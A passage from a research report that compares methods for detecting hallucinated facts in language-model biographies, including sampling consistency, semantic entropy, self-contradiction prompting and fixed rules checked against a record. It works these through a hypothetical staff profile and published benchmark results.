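| Wikipedia paragraph, entailment | 91.18 | 48.14 | 71.61 |
| Wikipedia paragraph, prompt | 93.59 | 65.26 | 73.11 |

The middle column is more informative than the 93.42 that people usually quote. For that task, the team removed the 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented from beginning to end. A detector can do well on those passages without distinguishing between sentences, since it only has to detect that GPT-3 had no information about the person. An editor more often faces a text like Marchbank's profile, which mixes supported and invented claims. The prompt version achieved about 76% of the possible improvement over random scoring on the full set, but only 33% on the mixed passages.

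The harder task also slightly understates how useful SelfCheckGPT is. Only entirely invented sentences count as targets, so flagging a sentence with one wrong date counts as a false alarm, even though most editors would want it flagged.

For the last two rows, the team replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. With the prompt version, this made almost no difference on the full set (93.59 against 93.42). In mixed passages it raised the score from 53.19 to 65.26, even though a single paragraph leaves out most of what is true about anyone. Repeated GPT-3 answers were therefore nearly as useful as the Wikipedia paragraph for recognizing a largely fictional passage, but much less useful for finding the fiction in a partly accurate one.

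Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025), in *SelfCheckAgent*, used GPT-4o as a stronger judge and had it reason step by step as it compared the same passages with their samples. The improvement was mainly in recognizing accurate sentences, where the score rose from 67.09 to 74.95. The score for finding inaccurate sentences rose only from 93.42 to 94.14.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Two answers can state the same fact in different words, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

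The method samples several answers to one question. Entailment software then puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The last step computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the clusters:

semantic entropy = −(the sum of P(c) × ln P(c) over all clusters c)

P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. When a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, the share of sampled answers in the cluster can replace P(c).

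Suppose the five answers to "Where was Tove Marchbank born?" are "Leeds", "In Leeds", "She was born in Leeds", "York" and "Bradford". The clusters contain three, one and one, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.95. If all five answers meant Leeds, it would be 0, and if all five named different places, it would be 1.61. A program that compared exact wording would also get 1.61 for the original five, because it would count the three Leeds answers as different.

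Farquhar and colleagues first tested this on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, with ten answers per question. They measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping.

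A biography needs extra steps because it isn't the answer to a single question. If a program regenerates one of its sentences, the new version may be about the person's family instead of her job, which looks like disagreement but only reflects the order in which the model presents its material. The team therefore had a language model split each biography into claims and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. For the claim that Marchbank studied at Sheffield, one question could be "Which university did Marchbank attend?" The original model answered each question three more times, and the program averaged the entropy over the six questions, counting the original claim as one of the answers. If more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program set the uncertainty to its maximum.

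They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The team checked the 150 claims by hand and judged 45 false. Semantic entropy identified the false claims substantially better than two simpler checks: asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true, and showing it several alternative answers before asking. When each method was used to discard the most doubtful claims, the remaining claims were most accurate with semantic entropy until about a fifth had been discarded. After that, showing GPT-4 the alternatives was narrowly better.

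This is a small test, and the claims within a biography aren't independent. The main source of error was the questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. The model also had the earlier part of the biography in its context whenever it answered, so its new answers could all build on the same mistake.

### From sentences to single facts

A high score for "She holds a degree in civil engineering from the University of Sheffield" doesn't tell the editor whether to doubt the degree, the subject or the university. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, score these separately. A language model turns the text into triples, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and does the same for every sample, using a shared list of names and relations so that the triples match. The simplest score is

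score of a fact = 1 − (samples that contain the fact ÷ all samples)

Another version skips the triples for the samples and has a model judge whether each sample's text supports the fact. This version worked best on the GPT-3 biographies. GPT-4o labeled 5,488 facts by comparing them with Wikipedia. Against these labels, the fact-level check had an AUC-PR of 93.41, compared with 86.18 for SelfCheckGPT and 65.79 for random scoring. The comparison favors the fact-level check because SelfCheckGPT scores only whole sentences, so every fact in a sentence got the same score. SelfCheckGPT was slightly better at finding inaccurate sentences, with 93.60 against 92.45.

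Sawczyn and colleagues also tested whether the extra detail is useful by having GPT-4o correct the GPT-3 passages from memory. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. The abstract's figure of a 35.5% increase for the last result is correct in relative terms, but 64% of the sentences were still false. Identifying the errors could help only to a limited extent, because GPT-4o still had to supply the correct facts itself.

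A second dataset, with questions on many subjects, was harder. The best fact-level method scored 48.52, SelfCheckGPT 46.91 and random scoring 21.70. That method simply counted matching triples and had been the weakest fact-level method on biographies, so a developer can't assume that the best method for one kind of text will be the best for another.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) used smaller units in *HalluEntity*. They divided 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had collected into 18,785 "entities", each a unit of meaning such as a date, a name or "strategic thinking". About 15% of the entities were false. The researchers tested scores based on the probabilities of individual words rather than on repeated sampling, because methods such as semantic entropy don't score each word.

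Plain word probabilities did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. The best method, Focus, ignores function words and carries suspicion scores forward from earlier words to later ones. Its AUROC was 0.78, and its AUC-PR was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for random scoring. At its best cut-off, it found 66% of the false entities, but only 38% of its flags were correct.

The false alarms arise partly because a true statement can continue in several ways. A biography of the actress Taral Hicks lists films she appeared in, and any of them could come first. Each title therefore has a low probability, although all are correct. Yeh and colleagues also found that word probabilities missed more errors towards the end of sentences, where false entities were most common.

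These scores may understate what the method can do. The researchers calculated the probabilities with 17 open models, none of which had written the biographies. In tests by Manakul and colleagues, probabilities from a substitute model did noticeably worse than GPT-3's own.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Focus's results imply that it flags about 19% of correct entities. Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking has an error rate of 3.7% per claim. If 3.7% of the entities in a text were false and Focus flagged the same share of correct entities, only about 12% of its flags would be right. As models make fewer errors, detectors must become more accurate, or readers will spend most of their time on false alarms.

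*Enoki* (2026) improved on Focus with a different method. It extracts fact-like units from the text and verifies them explicitly, and it reached an AUC-PR of 0.55 on the same dataset. GPT-5.2, prompted to find the errors directly, reached 0.37.

### What repeated sampling costs

GPT-3's passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one short biography with the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT takes 160 yes-or-no judgements if 20 more passages are sampled. Semantic entropy requires 18 new answers for each claim, or almost 130 per biography in the GPT-4 experiment, and a model must also write the questions. FactSelfCheck adds the work of extracting facts.

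Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. When Manakul and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages had a correlation with human scores of 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. They suggest the entailment version as the most practical, since it runs on a much smaller model and did nearly as well in most tests. In an article from the University of Oxford, Yarin Gal, the senior author of the semantic entropy study, argues that getting answers is easy compared with making them reliable, and that the extra computing is worthwhile where reliability matters.

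His argument is weaker if a cheaper method works as well. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compared detectors on ten models and eight sets of questions. Their own method, the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES), needs only the original answer. For each word, it calculates how evenly the model's probabilities were spread over the possible next words. It then combines the average of these entropies with the highest one:

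CES = √(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

F(h) is the share of words in a reference collection whose entropy is h or less, so a single very uncertain word can raise the score of an otherwise confident answer. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight question sets for two of the models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
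| Semantic entropy | 0.53 to 0.77 | 0.53 to 0.65 |
| CES, version without labels | 0.57 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.74 |

CES beat SelfCheckGPT in 80% of the 80 combinations of model and question set, though by only 0.034 on average. Its advantage over semantic entropy was not statistically significant. CES also matched methods that need several times as much computation, so it is worth trying first wherever the provider releases word probabilities. SelfCheckGPT works with providers that don't release them.

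In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found similarly modest results with four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With five samples per question, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.638. Having the model evaluate its own answer did better, at 0.688. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, the reverse of what it should be.

These results are much weaker than the 93.42 from the GPT-3 biographies, but AUROC and AUC-PR are on different scales, and both 2026 studies used question answering instead of biographies. The larger study used short answers and had another language model label the wrong ones. The models tested were also not current. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the results don't show whether SelfCheckGPT does better or worse on biographies that models write at the end of 2026.

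### When every sample repeats the same falsehood

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of truth. Farquhar conceded the problem with this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced his team's work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured how badly this affects detectors by separating the errors that models repeat from the ones that vary. Detectors reached an AUROC of up to about 0.90 on errors that varied, but on repeated errors semantic entropy did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. This result is partly due to the study's design. It selected the repeated errors because the samples agreed, so any measure of disagreement will rate them as safe, often safer than right answers with some variation. More worryingly, detectors trained on the model's hidden states also did much worse on repeated errors,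 so access to the model's internals doesn't fully solve the problem.

No study here counts repeated falsehoods in biographies, but the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA gives a rough idea of how often they occur with short factual questions. The safeguard is in effect a self-consistency check with two samples, so a wrong answer gets through only if both agree. Their rounded results can be used to estimate how many wrong answers survived the check and how many right ones it removed.

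| Model | Wrong answers that survived | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 32% | about 14% |
| GPT-5 | about 32% | about 14% |
| Grok 4 | about 32% | about 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 67% | about 8% |

For three of the four models, asking twice caught roughly two-thirds of the errors. For Claude Opus 4.5, it caught only a third, perhaps because that model had declined a third of the questions and mostly guessed when it strongly favored one answer. If this explanation is right, training a model to abstain removes the errors that a consistency check would have caught most easily and leaves those the model tends to repeat. Asking more times would expose some of the remaining errors, but requiring all the answers to agree would also remove more right answers.

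A model can repeat the same false claim about a person in every sample for several reasons. The simplest is that the claim appeared in the training text. Another is that the model confused two people with the same name. If it gave Marchbank her namesake's fraud conviction in every sample, a self-consistency check would pass the most damaging claim in the biography while flagging a harmless disagreement over her year of birth.

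A more general weakness is that invented answers can agree when an attribute has few likely values. Suppose a model has no information about Marchbank but gives "married" a probability of 0.9 for anyone of her age and profession. If five samples mention her marital status, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five describe her as married. Five random birthdays would almost never match. The blind guesses that Kang and colleagues observed after fine-tuning could make this worse, since every sample may contain the same guess.

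Most samples would probably also include Marchbank's degree in civil engineering, which is true but missing from her employer's record. So when a description is written from a record, agreement between samples can't replace checking it against that record, however many samples the editor draws.

### True answers that disagree

Correct answers can fail the check too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. Both were right, but the clustering software put them in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the full date, so semantic entropy wrongly predicted a confabulation. Sampled biographies often differ in similar ways, with one naming a city and another its suburb, or one giving a profession and another a job title.

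For biographies, the team used a looser rule that counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it can also hide real disagreements. For example, "1 October 1998" and "3 November 1998" both entail "1998" but contradict each other. A program that compares each new answer with only one member of a cluster could group all three if "1998" came first.

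The number of right answers lost in the SimpleQA table is an upper estimate of how often such harmless variation causes trouble there, since some will have been lost because the second answer was wrong. With long texts, there is the added problem that some samples may not mention the fact being checked. Questions about a single fact avoid this problem, as does checking two statements about the same fact for a contradiction.

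### Rephrasing the question or asking another model

Repeated answers may share a falsehood because they all come from the same request to the same model. *SAC3* (2023) therefore adds two comparisons to ordinary self-consistency, using answers to a reworded question with the same meaning and answers from a different model.

Rewording the question can reveal answers that depend on how it is asked. A model might consistently reply "Sheffield" to "Where did Marchbank study?" but "Leeds" to "Which university awarded Marchbank her degree?" Asking only the first question, even a hundred times, would not reveal the disagreement.

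Rewording the prompt can't expose errors that appear whatever the prompt. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) calls these errors "persistent" and distinguishes them from errors that change with the prompt. In one example, two versions of Llama 3 8B make the same mistake on a medical test. A standard benchmark treats the two mistakes as identical, but the chat version gives the same wrong answer consistently. The paper associates persistent errors with wrong or partial information, misconceptions and myths in the training data.

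A second model is more likely to expose an invention, because its developer may have trained it on different text and fine-tuned it differently. Five models invented a research group for Martin Monperrus, and comparing any two of them would have exposed the invention because each gave a different name. But three models falsely called him a European Research Council laureate, and comparing any two of those would have made the claim look confirmed.

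The check can also flag true claims, because a second model with less information about the person than the first may contradict them or leave them out. This is most likely for little-known people. If both models lack information about someone like Marchbank, their agreement on a degree in civil engineering shows only that they made the same sensible guess.

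## What does it show when a model contradicts itself?

Suppose a model writes that Tove Marchbank was born in 1981 and, when the web editor asks again, that she was born in 1984. She can only have one year of birth, so at least one date is false. The editor can conclude this without looking anything up or knowing anything about Marchbank. Most disagreement between samples is weaker evidence, because one sample may leave a fact out or state it less precisely than another.

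The contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. Marchbank may have been born in 1981, in 1984 or in some other year. Matching answers can also be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five different prompts on 77 of 200 multiple-choice medical questions.

The two statements must also be incompatible, not just different. "Marchbank works in Leeds" and "Marchbank works in York" can both be true if she changed offices. She could also have studied at two universities and won several prizes. The argument is conclusive only for attributes that allow a single value, such as a date of birth.

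### Making the model state a fact twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built a method for finding and removing errors on this argument. A model usually states each fact once, so they make it state the fact again. One of their examples is ChatGPT's description of William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher at MIT:

1. ChatGPT writes that Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States.
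2. A small program extracts a triple from the sentence, consisting of a subject ("He"), a relation ("was born") and an object (the date).
3. The program hides the object. It gives ChatGPT Freeman's name, the preceding sentences and the incomplete triple, and asks for a sentence that fills the gap. ChatGPT now writes that he was born in 1960.
4. A checking model, here also ChatGPT, reads both sentences, explains whether they conflict, and then answers yes or no.
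5. If the answer is yes, the checking model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail. The result is "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. The method removed the error but could not find the right year. In the full version, the program goes through the text three times, then deletes any sentence that still produces a conflict.

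Hiding only the triple's object is a compromise. If the prompt constrains the second sentence too little, the sentence may be about something else, and if it constrains it too much, the model repeats itself. The researchers found contradictions for 5.1% of sentences when they asked ChatGPT to continue the text, 0.2% when they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, and 17.7% when they gave it the incomplete triple. The contradiction rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

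### How often the models contradicted themselves

Mündler and colleagues had four models describe 30 subjects with Wikipedia pages, three times each, which gave 360 descriptions. Just over half of the subjects were real people. The rest included a constellation, a stadium, a judo championship and Homer Simpson, so the results aren't specific to biography. The researchers left out subjects that the models declined to describe. Two annotators judged each pair of sentences, then discussed their disagreements.

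The table's second column gives the share of sentences for which the method produced at least one contradiction. The third gives the share of contradictions that the annotators could not settle from Wikipedia or a web search. The last three show how well ChatGPT did as the checker.

| Writer | Sentences with a contradiction | Could not be settled online | Precision | Recall | Contradictions removed |
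|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 35.2% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 72.9% | 89.0% | 85.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 20.5% | 74.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

The F1 scores were between 79% and 84%. The method also did better than three versions of SelfCheckGPT, but these did not include the entailment and prompt versions, which had worked best in SelfCheckGPT's own tests.

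On 100 more subjects, ChatGPT flagged 12.7% of its own sentences, more often for obscure subjects than for popular ones, but nobody checked those flags by hand.

Giving a model documents to read reduced contradictions but did not eliminate them. On about 1,500 short factual questions, ChatGPT flagged contradictions in 18.2% of its own answers without documents and 12.7% with them. For Llama 2, the rate fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. The remaining contradictions often arose when the retrieved text was irrelevant or lacked the answer. A search that found nothing about Marchbank's education would create the same situation.

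The method was expensive for its time. An average ChatGPT description took 259 tokens to write, and detection used 79 times as many, or about 20,000, which cost four cents at 2023 prices. The prompts repeat all the preceding sentences, so checking a description twice as long takes roughly four times as many tokens.

### How much a flag tells the editor

An F1 of 80% measures only how well the checker recognises conflicts between two sentences, not what share of false claims the method finds. If a model states the same falsehood twice, the two sentences don't conflict, so missing the falsehood doesn't lower recall.

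A contradiction doesn't prove that the sentence the editor is checking is false, because the error might be in the second sentence. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators judged both sentences non-factual, and in the other 36.9%, only one. If the original sentence was the non-factual one in half of those remaining cases, it was at fault in about 82% of all contradictions. But only 84.2% of the checker's flags were real contradictions, so about 69% of its flags would be real contradictions in which the original sentence was at fault. Some of the false alarms will also have been on non-factual sentences by chance.

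The annotators marked a sentence as factual if they found support for it online and as non-factual otherwise, so the 63.1% presumably includes the 35.2% of contradictions that they could not settle online. The share in which both sentences were demonstrably false could then be as low as 28%. The distinction matters less for an editor who wants to publish only supported claims, since she should not print either sentence.

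That 35.2% is also the best argument for the method. You can't use a search engine to find out how many children Marchbank has if no web page mentions them, but two incompatible answers still show that the model is unreliable on this point.

### Whether the checker notices

A contradiction is only useful if the checking model detects it, and the weaker models in the 2023 test usually didn't. On ChatGPT's descriptions, Llama 2 detected 45.8% of the contradictions and Vicuna 25.1%. In one case, ChatGPT wrote in one sentence that the musician Diane Arkenstone was born in Nebraska and in another that she was born in California. Vicuna classified the sentences as not contradictory, on the grounds that both are American states, that she might have moved, and that she might have been mistaken about her own birthplace.

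Contradictions were also harder to find in text written by stronger models. GPT-4 found 82.1% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text but only 65.7% in its own, where the differences were subtler. Making ChatGPT answer yes or no without explaining first lowered its recall from 83.2% to 65.4%.

Training models to reason seems to have made them much better at spotting simple contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about the positions of imaginary places, and allowed them to reply that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 99% and DeepSeek-R1 in only 58%.

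Finding a conflict somewhere in a longer text is harder. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 1,646 texts, some with contradictions and some without. They scored each model by the average of its accuracy on the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol scored highest, at 77.1%. The other five scored between 58.5% and 73.3%. They were cheap "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability instead of an explanation. One of them, jev, missed 49% of the contradictions that researchers had inserted into news, Wikipedia and story documents.

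gpt-6-sol's stated confidence was not much help in spotting its mistakes. Across five types of hallucination, it stated a confidence of at least 90% for 69% of its errors. An editor who reviewed only the verdicts the model was unsure about would miss most of its errors.

### Facts stated far apart

Mündler and colleagues compare only sentences written for the same position in a text. If the opening of Marchbank's profile says she joined the firm in 2016 and the last paragraph says she joined straight after graduating in 2009, their method does not compare the two statements.

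Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, studied contradictions in long machine-written stories and found them most often in facts and dates, and around the middle of the narrative. Contradictions were also more common where the model's probabilities for the next token were more evenly spread. A staff profile is much shorter than these stories, so it has less room for contradictions, but a long biography or a summary of a large case file has as much room as the stories do.

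A small comparison suggests that models miss contradictions mainly because the text is long. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 found one of 13 contradictions that a human reader had identified in full research papers. When the researchers gave it only the relevant sections, it found 12. This only helps if someone knows which sections to extract. GPT-5 also found five contradictions in the full papers that the human had missed.

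In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shorten the text without knowing where the conflict is. Their program prompts a model to list inconsistent sentences, deletes those sentences, and repeats this until the model finds no more. A final prompt filters the list. On documents averaging 38 sentences, this method located the inconsistent sentence better than other prompts did, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained one.

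### Inventions that never conflict

Hiding the object can make the check miss an invented fact, a problem Mündler and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a biography falsely states that Marchbank won the Northern Bridges Award. The program hides the award's name and asks the model to complete "She won". The model may now name a different award, but a person can win two awards, so the sentences don't contradict each other. A strict checker would therefore pass both sentences, while a careless one would mistake the different awards for a contradiction.

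The same would apply to a false conviction for fraud. The incomplete triple "She was convicted of" already assumes a conviction, so the model only has to supply a crime. Fraud would match the first statement, and theft would be compatible with it. The prompt therefore tests the details of the conviction but not whether there was one. An editor could avoid this by asking "Does Marchbank have a criminal record?", although a model may still give the same false answer every time.

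The prompt includes the preceding text, so the new answer can also build on a mistake in that text, as in the semantic entropy test on biographies.

Training can make falsehoods harder to detect through contradictions if it turns occasional falsehoods into regular ones. Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarded falsehoods became more likely and stayed that way. They didn't test whether contradictions became rarer as a result, but a model that gives the same wrong university 90% of the time will contradict itself less often than one that divides its answers among five.

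### What removal leaves behind

Mündler and colleagues report that their revisions of ChatGPT's text kept 100.8% of its "informative facts". This figure is misleading, because they counted a sentence as informative if it didn't produce a contradiction. "William T. Freeman was born in the United States" therefore counts in full, although the revision removed the date, which a reader would probably want. Deleting every flagged sentence kept 89.4% on the same measure.

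Their published examples show the loss more clearly. From a description of the Canadian historian Thomas Chapais, the program removed his dates of birth and death and his presidency of the Royal Society of Canada. In a description of the television series *Black Mirror*, the original sentence correctly stated that the series began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix, but the comparison sentence falsely stated that it began on Netflix. The revision kept only the move to Netflix, so an error in the comparison sentence led the program to remove a true fact.

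Removing a conflicting detail can also leave a more basic error in place. Vicuna wrote that the actress Naomi Watts was married to Liev Schreiber from 2007 to 2021. The revision removed the dates but kept the false claim that they had married. The vaguer sentence is harder to disprove because it no longer gives readers a wedding year to check.

A revised sentence can be true even if the source doesn't support it. If the second version of Marchbank's profile gave her one son instead of two daughters, the checking model might reduce the sentence to "She is married and has a family". That would be correct, but her employer's record would still contain nothing about her marriage or family.

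### Later versions of the method

Newer models still change their answers when the wording of a question changes. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded SimpleQA questions, checked that the meaning was the same, and removed random sampling as a cause of variation. The grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) varied across wordings for 29.7% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 33.8% with GPT-4o. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models and step-by-step reasoning gave more stable answers, but the answers still varied considerably.

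These figures are not contradiction rates, because two answers can get different grades without contradicting each other, as when one is right and the other is a refusal. Answers that give two different wrong birth dates do contradict each other, but they get the same grade.

In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) replaced the incomplete triple with a question. Their program, ConFactCheck, picks out names, dates and similar details, writes a question for each, and has a model answer it. If the new answer doesn't match the original detail, the program flags that detail. If it matches, the program still flags the detail if the model gave several alternatives similar probabilities. This second check can catch some errors that a model repeats with little confidence.

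On the GPT-3 biographies, ConFactCheck had an AUC-PR of 0.86 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 with Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.92 and 0.90 with the same models, and random scoring would get 0.73. GPT-3 wrote the biographies but other models answered the questions, so this wasn't strictly a test of self-contradiction.

ConFactCheck's main attraction is that it needed an average of 3.8 model calls, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. But Gupta and colleagues measured this on short answers to trivia questions. The program makes one call per detail, so a biography full of names and dates would need many more. It can also write ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the building named after?", which a model can't answer reliably without knowing which building is meant.

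Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, compare how different models answer reworded versions of a prompt. Their program, Finch-Zk, then uses the other answers to correct the passages it flags, so it can replace a wrong detail instead of only deleting it. On difficult science questions, this raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%. But the replacement also comes from a model, so for someone like Marchbank it could be another guess.

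Finch-Zk's detection results also show that finding false statements is much harder than recognising conflicts. On 847 responses from several subject areas, it found 53.1% of the sentences that people had labelled as errors, and 45.8% of its flags were right. Its F1 of 49.2% was only slightly higher than SelfCheckGPT's 46.8%. The rates of 15.7% to 22.9% describe models that are now obsolete, and none of these later studies measures how often a 2026 model contradicts itself in a biography.

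## What can fixed rules and comparison with evidence catch?

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with each other or with other models' answers, so they miss any invention the answers share. A web editor who has Tove Marchbank's record can check the profile against it instead. The method that needs the fewest resources is a set of fixed rules, which a program applies the same way every time. When a rule rejects something, the program can show the editor which word triggered it.

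### Five rules for a staff profile

Suppose that the editor's program applies these rules to every profile before she sees it:

1. Every name of a person, place, organisation or award must occur in the record.
2. Every number and date must occur in the record.
3. The dates must fit together, so nobody can graduate before birth or win a race after death.
4. The profile must not mention health, religion, sexuality or crime unless the record does.
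5. Every sentence must follow one of two patterns: "[Name] is a [job] at [employer]" or "[She/He] has worked for the firm in [city] since [start year]".

The program first normalises both texts by converting equivalent forms into a single one. For example, "Harrow and Pell" becomes "Harrow & Pell", and "two" becomes 2. It must then compare each number in full, because otherwise the 2 from "two daughters" would match the first digit of Marchbank's start year, 2016.

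The original profile of Marchbank makes four claims that the record supports and six that it doesn't. A model could also have described her like this in 2026:

> Award-winning bridge inspector Tove Marchbank joined Harrow & Pell Engineering a decade ago. A devoted mother, she works in Yorkshire.

This version contains seven claims. The record supports her job, her employer, the date she joined (2016 was a decade ago) and the location (Leeds is in Yorkshire). It does not support the claims about the award, motherhood and devotion.

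In the table, a hit is an unsupported claim that the rule flags, a miss is an unsupported claim that it doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it flags. Each flag applies to the claim whose detail triggered it.

| Rule | Original: hits | Original: misses | Original: false alarms | Reworded: hits | Reworded: misses | Reworded: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
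| 2. Numbers and dates | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3. Dates fit together | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4. Barred subjects | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rules 1 to 4 together | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Sentence patterns | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

On the original profile, the name rule flags the University of Sheffield and the Northern Bridges Award, and the number rule flags 2021 and the two daughters. Both rules miss the degree in civil engineering and the marriage, because neither claim contains a name or a number. A rule that checked whether every word of the profile appears in the record might miss the degree too, since "engineering" is part of the employer's name.

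The four claims the rules flagged happen to be the four false ones, and the two they did not flag are true. This makes the rules look better than they are. If the model had written that Marchbank had a degree in geology, the claim would have been false, and the first four rules would still have passed it.

The date rule finds no error because a prize in 2021 is compatible with a job that began in 2016. Its main advantage is that it can work without a record. For example, a program with the birth and death dates of Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt could reject the invented meeting between them. But most invented dates are plausible. The wrong years that some models gave for Martin Monperrus's doctorate fit the rest of his life as well as the correct year does.

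The ban on sensitive subjects also flags nothing here, but it would block the most damaging mistake discussed so far, which was attributing a namesake's fraud conviction to Marchbank. It does not cover her marriage unless the editor adds family life to the list of banned subjects.

The sentence patterns work perfectly on the original profile but reject everything in the reworded one. If every sentence has to follow a pattern, a program could fill in the blanks and the employer wouldn't need a language model. A looser format could let the model write freely but require it to name the field each sentence is based on. That would make the editor's work easier, but the model could still name "Employer" as the field for a sentence about an award.

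### Wording that rules can't handle

The first four rules catch nothing in the reworded profile. "Award-winning" implies an award without naming one, and "devoted mother" uses ordinary words to claim that Marchbank has children and is devoted to them. The editor could add "award-winning" to a list of banned phrases, but then the model might write "prize-winning", "much-honoured" or "recognised by her peers".

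The two false alarms come from legitimate rewording, as the record contains neither "Yorkshire" nor "a decade". A list of English towns and a calendar would fix these two cases, but the next profile might contain "northern England" or "since the year of the Brexit referendum".

A more serious weakness is that the rules check whether details occur in the record, not how they relate to each other. "Tove Marchbank founded Harrow & Pell Engineering in Leeds in 2016" uses only names and numbers from the record, so it passes the first four rules, although she is an employee.

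The bar on mentioning crime can fail for the same reason. In 2023, ChatGPT wrongly included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, among the people found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia. Fortune (2023) reports that Hood did work there, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes and faced no charges. An accurate record of his career would therefore mention bribery, so a rule that permits any subject found in the record would also permit the false claim that he was convicted. The rule could also reject harmless text, such as "health and safety officer" when the record gives only "safety officer".

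### How good is the evidence for rules?

There is little controlled evidence on rules alone. The tests below used news summaries, basketball reports, restaurant descriptions and chemistry reviews, so they give only a rough idea of how rules would perform on profiles of people.

*SummaC* (2021) comes closest to a direct test. It compares ways of finding errors in news summaries, including the name rule by itself, which flags a summary if it names a person, place or organisation that does not occur in the article. Averaged over six datasets, the name rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on faulty summaries) was 56.8%, where guessing would score 50%. The best entailment method scored 74.4%. The gap was much smaller, 63.3% against 66.4%, on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, which contain many additions from outside the article. The name rule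 was also about 130 times faster, at 55,900 documents a minute.

In Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, annotators marked every error in 60 basketball reports that three systems had written from tables of game statistics. They found 474 wrong numbers, 317 wrong names (including days of the week), 334 wrong words such as "strong" for a team that had played badly, and 89 other problems. Even a perfect check of names and numbers would have missed about 35% of these errors. A rule that only checks whether a number occurs in the table would miss more, because a score that is wrong for one player may be in the table for another.

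Many of the wrong names concerned the next game, which was not in the data. The systems guessed the opponent and the day, usually wrongly, much as the model guessed Marchbank's university. Other text was misleading in context. In one example, Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Four groups submitted checks for these reports, some partly based on rules. All the automatic checks did poorly on errors that depended on calculation or inference.

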